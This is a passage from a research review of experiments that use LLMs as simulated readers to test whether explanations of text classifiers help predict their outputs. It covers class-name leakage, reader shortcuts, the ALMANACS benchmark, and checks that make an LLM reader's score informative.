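In their 2026 follow-up, Poché and colleagues extended the test to word-level attributions from LIME and to rationales, which are short justifications that a small LLM writes for single labels. They used six text datasets and four LLM readers. The table shows whether each explanation significantly changed the reader's score when the prompt contained the real class names.

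| Added to the prompt | Qwen-3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts for each class, no examples | Higher | Higher | Higher | No clear change |
| Concepts for each class, with examples | Higher | No clear change | Higher | Lower |
| Concepts for each class and each example | Higher | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| LIME scores for each example | Higher | No clear change | No clear change | Lower |
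| Rationale for each example | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | Lower |

With the first three readers, concepts generally added one to three points to scores that averaged about 64% to 68%. Attributions helped only Qwen, and rationales helped none of the readers. Llama, the weakest of the four, scored lower with almost every kind of explanation. These experiments come close to comparing class-level text with word-level attribution on the same text classifiers. However, the class-level concepts lead by only a point or two, the readers are LLMs, and the concepts are lists of activating words rather than class summaries.

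The gains may be so small because the explanations contain little that the readers didn't already know, or because the readers don't use them. Poché and colleagues think that LLM readers mostly take a shortcut and label each text by their own judgement.

In some of the tests, the prompt gave readers only the task and the class names. Without any information about the classifier, they scored above 70% on several datasets. When half the items are classifier errors, that score requires matching at least 40% of the errors, or 50% if the reader matches only 90% of the correct labels. A reader can do this without any insight into the classifier if both make the same mistakes on ambiguous texts. For instance, one set of biographies contained only professors, psychologists and teachers, and both could mislabel a psychologist who lectures at a university as a professor.

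The shortcut is easier to see on IMDB film reviews. With only the class names, all four readers gave the true label more than 90% of the time. Whatever the prompt contained, they matched the classifier on only 45% to 53% of reviews, which is what a reader who ignores the classifier would score on a balanced set.

The content of the explanations also had surprisingly little effect on readers' scores. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained the label "dentist" with a concept that counts against it, using words such as "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty". Another gave "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth" as evidence for it. Readers scored 71.2% on average with either method. Telling readers to reproduce the classifier's output, even where they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores.

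Explanations helped most when the labels were emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, because a reader that is less sure of its own answer has more reason to use the explanation. The explanations seldom changed the readers' predictions, but Poché and colleagues stress that this does not prove the readers ignored them.

They also compared two ways of describing a concept, a list of its top words and a label written by an LLM. Word lists scored significantly higher in five of the six prompt types that used concepts, with no significant difference in the sixth. This suggests that an LLM's wording doesn't always communicate better than the raw words. It is weak evidence against class summaries, though, because each label described a single concept and not everything that leads to a class. Three of the six prompt types also had anonymous class names, where a list containing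 "Dentistry" and "teeth" may score well for another reason.

### Winning by naming the class

Class names were anonymized to make readers depend on the explanation, but Poché and colleagues showed that this also raises the scores of explanations that reveal the names. They added a deliberately empty method, classes-as-concepts, in which each class's only concept is its own name. If the classifier labels a biography "surgeon", the explanation is "surgeon".

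With real class names, the classes-as-concepts explanation is redundant, and it scored within 0.2 points of no explanation. With anonymous names, it scored 13.8 points above no explanation and 2.2 points above the best genuine method, which itself gained about 12. Classes-as-concepts contains no information about how the classifier works. It wins because a reader who learns that Class_0 means "surgeon" can go back to labelling biographies by its own judgement. Much of the genuine methods' gain may also come from revealing what the classes mean.

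How much a leaked name helps depends on the number of labels. In a test balanced so that the classifier is right on half the items, a reader who always gives the true label scores 50%. With two labels, guessing also scores 50%, so a leaked name can help only a reader whose mistakes resemble the classifier's. With three labels, guessing scores 33%, so the name can raise the score by 17 points even if the reader predicts none of the classifier's errors. Most of the settings that Poché and colleagues tested had three or more labels.

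Deleting the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because synonyms and related words also reveal them. Class summaries are especially likely to contain such words. If a summary of Class_1 mentions praise for the acting, the reader knows that Class_1 means "positive", even if the rest of the summary is wrong. A test with anonymous class names therefore also needs the control text that only defines the labels, which is the prose version of classes-as-concepts.

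The 2026 experiments tested only readers that had at most 15 billion parameters (the learned numbers in a model) and did not reason step by step before answering. Larger models that do reason might follow an explanation more carefully, but they might also be better at labelling the texts unaided, which would make them more likely to take the shortcut.

### An earlier null result and a useful check

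*ALMANACS* is designed to remove the shortcut by using questions with no correct answer. Mills and colleagues had two fairly small language models answer yes-or-no questions about invented dilemmas on twelve topics, including hiring decisions and moral conflicts, and then explained the answers. Each question came from a template with five variable phrases, and the test questions included new phrases. GPT-4, acting as the reader, received ten similar questions, each with the model's probability of answering "yes", and had to predict that probability for a new question.

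Mills and colleagues measured the reader's error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction:

$$\mathrm{KL}=y\,\ln\frac{y}{\tilde y}+(1-y)\,\ln\frac{1-y}{1-\tilde y}$$

Here $y$ is the model's probability of "yes" and $\tilde y$ is the reader's prediction of it. If the model's probability is 0.7 and the reader predicts 0.5, the divergence is about 0.08.

Without explanations, the average was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. Mills and colleagues added one of four kinds of explanation to the ten examples: a similar question with a different answer, the model's own reasoning, the words with the largest attention weights, or the words with the largest integrated gradients. With these explanations, the averages were 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second, so none of them reliably helped.

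A null result like this could mean that GPT-4 can't use explanations. To test this, Mills and colleagues built an artificial model that scored each of the five phrases and added up the weighted scores, then wrote accurate explanations of it by hand. A rough description of how much each part of the question mattered, and in which direction, cut GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30. The exact weights cut it to 0.16. GPT-4 could therefore use an accurate explanation, at least of a simple model, which makes it more likely that the null result was due to the four real methods.

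The rough description is also closer to a class summary than any of the four real methods, because it describes the model's general behaviour instead of one answer. The result is encouraging for accurate global explanations in words. But Mills and colleagues knew the rule when they wrote the description, whereas an LLM that writes a class summary has to discover it. The reader's error was also much larger to begin with, which left more room for improvement.

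### People and LLMs on the same questions

The ten people in Mills and colleagues' study answered a sample of the same questions, from five of the topics. As with GPT-4, no explanation clearly improved their predictions overall. Mills and colleagues take this agreement as support for using an LLM reader, but the support is fairly weak because the people and GPT-4 would agree just as well if they had all ignored the explanations.

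On hiring decisions, the model's own reasoning and the lists of important words helped people but made no difference to GPT-4. GPT-4 also predicted more accurately than people on almost every topic and with almost every explanation. It could learn so much from the ten examples that explanations had less to add. Mills and colleagues therefore expect an LLM reader to miss real benefits to people more often than it finds false ones.

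The time-series rules of Martí-Pérez and colleagues allow a rough comparison of LLM and human readers given class-level text. On the dataset with an easily described difference between classes, the rules raised accuracy by 27 points for GPT-5.1 and 13 points for people. On heart traces, neither changed by more than three points. GPT-5.1's results correctly indicated which dataset's rules would help people, but were a poor estimate of how much.

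LLM readers may be less reliable when the explanation contains numbers. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bombassei De Bona and colleagues, which found that LLMs reproduce human conclusions about the broad qualities of explanations but do worse at checking numerical details. *ConSim* cites the same study as grounds for replacing people with LLMs. The study may justify using an LLM to judge whether a text is clear, but it gives less reason to trust an LLM's comparison of class summaries with word scores, because word scores are numbers.

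An LLM can also misuse an explanation in ways that a person probably would not. In one of Hong and Roth's examples, the question was who people thought had killed Tugh Temür. Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would answer "El Temür". After reading the model's reasoning, which names El Temür as a poisoner, it changed its prediction to "no answer". In another example, the explanation helped by supplying a fact about the passage rather than about the model. The reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, which led GPT-5-mini to predict correctly that the model would decline to say when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded.

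### When an LLM reader is informative

An LLM reader's score is informative if good explanations raise it and empty ones don't. Researchers can check both before comparing real class summaries. For a film-review classifier with a planted quirk, they can give the reader an accurate description of the quirk and test whether the reader then predicts more labels correctly on the affected reviews. If it doesn't, a null result for the real summaries is not evidence against them. The label definitions can serve as the empty explanation. If the reader scores as well with them as with the summaries, it is relying on its own judgement of the reviews.

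Once a simulated reader has passed these checks, it is well suited to sorting many candidate texts. An LLM might write fifty summaries of one class, which is too many to test on people. If a summary helps the simulated reader predict the classifier's outputs better than the label definition does, particularly on reviews that the classifier gets wrong, it must contain usable information about the classifier, though people may not be able to use it. A summary that fails this test might still help people, since they predict less accurately than a capable LLM to begin with and have more to gain.

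LLM readers are least informative about the choice between highlights and class summaries. An LLM has every highlighted review and its exact scores in its prompt, while people have to remember what they have read, so a short summary helps them in a way it doesn't help an LLM. But an LLM may also understand another LLM's vague wording better than a person would, which would make summaries look more useful to people than they are. Nobody has measured either of these opposing biases, so even a clear win for one format with an LLM reader would need to be confirmed with people on a sample of the same reviews.
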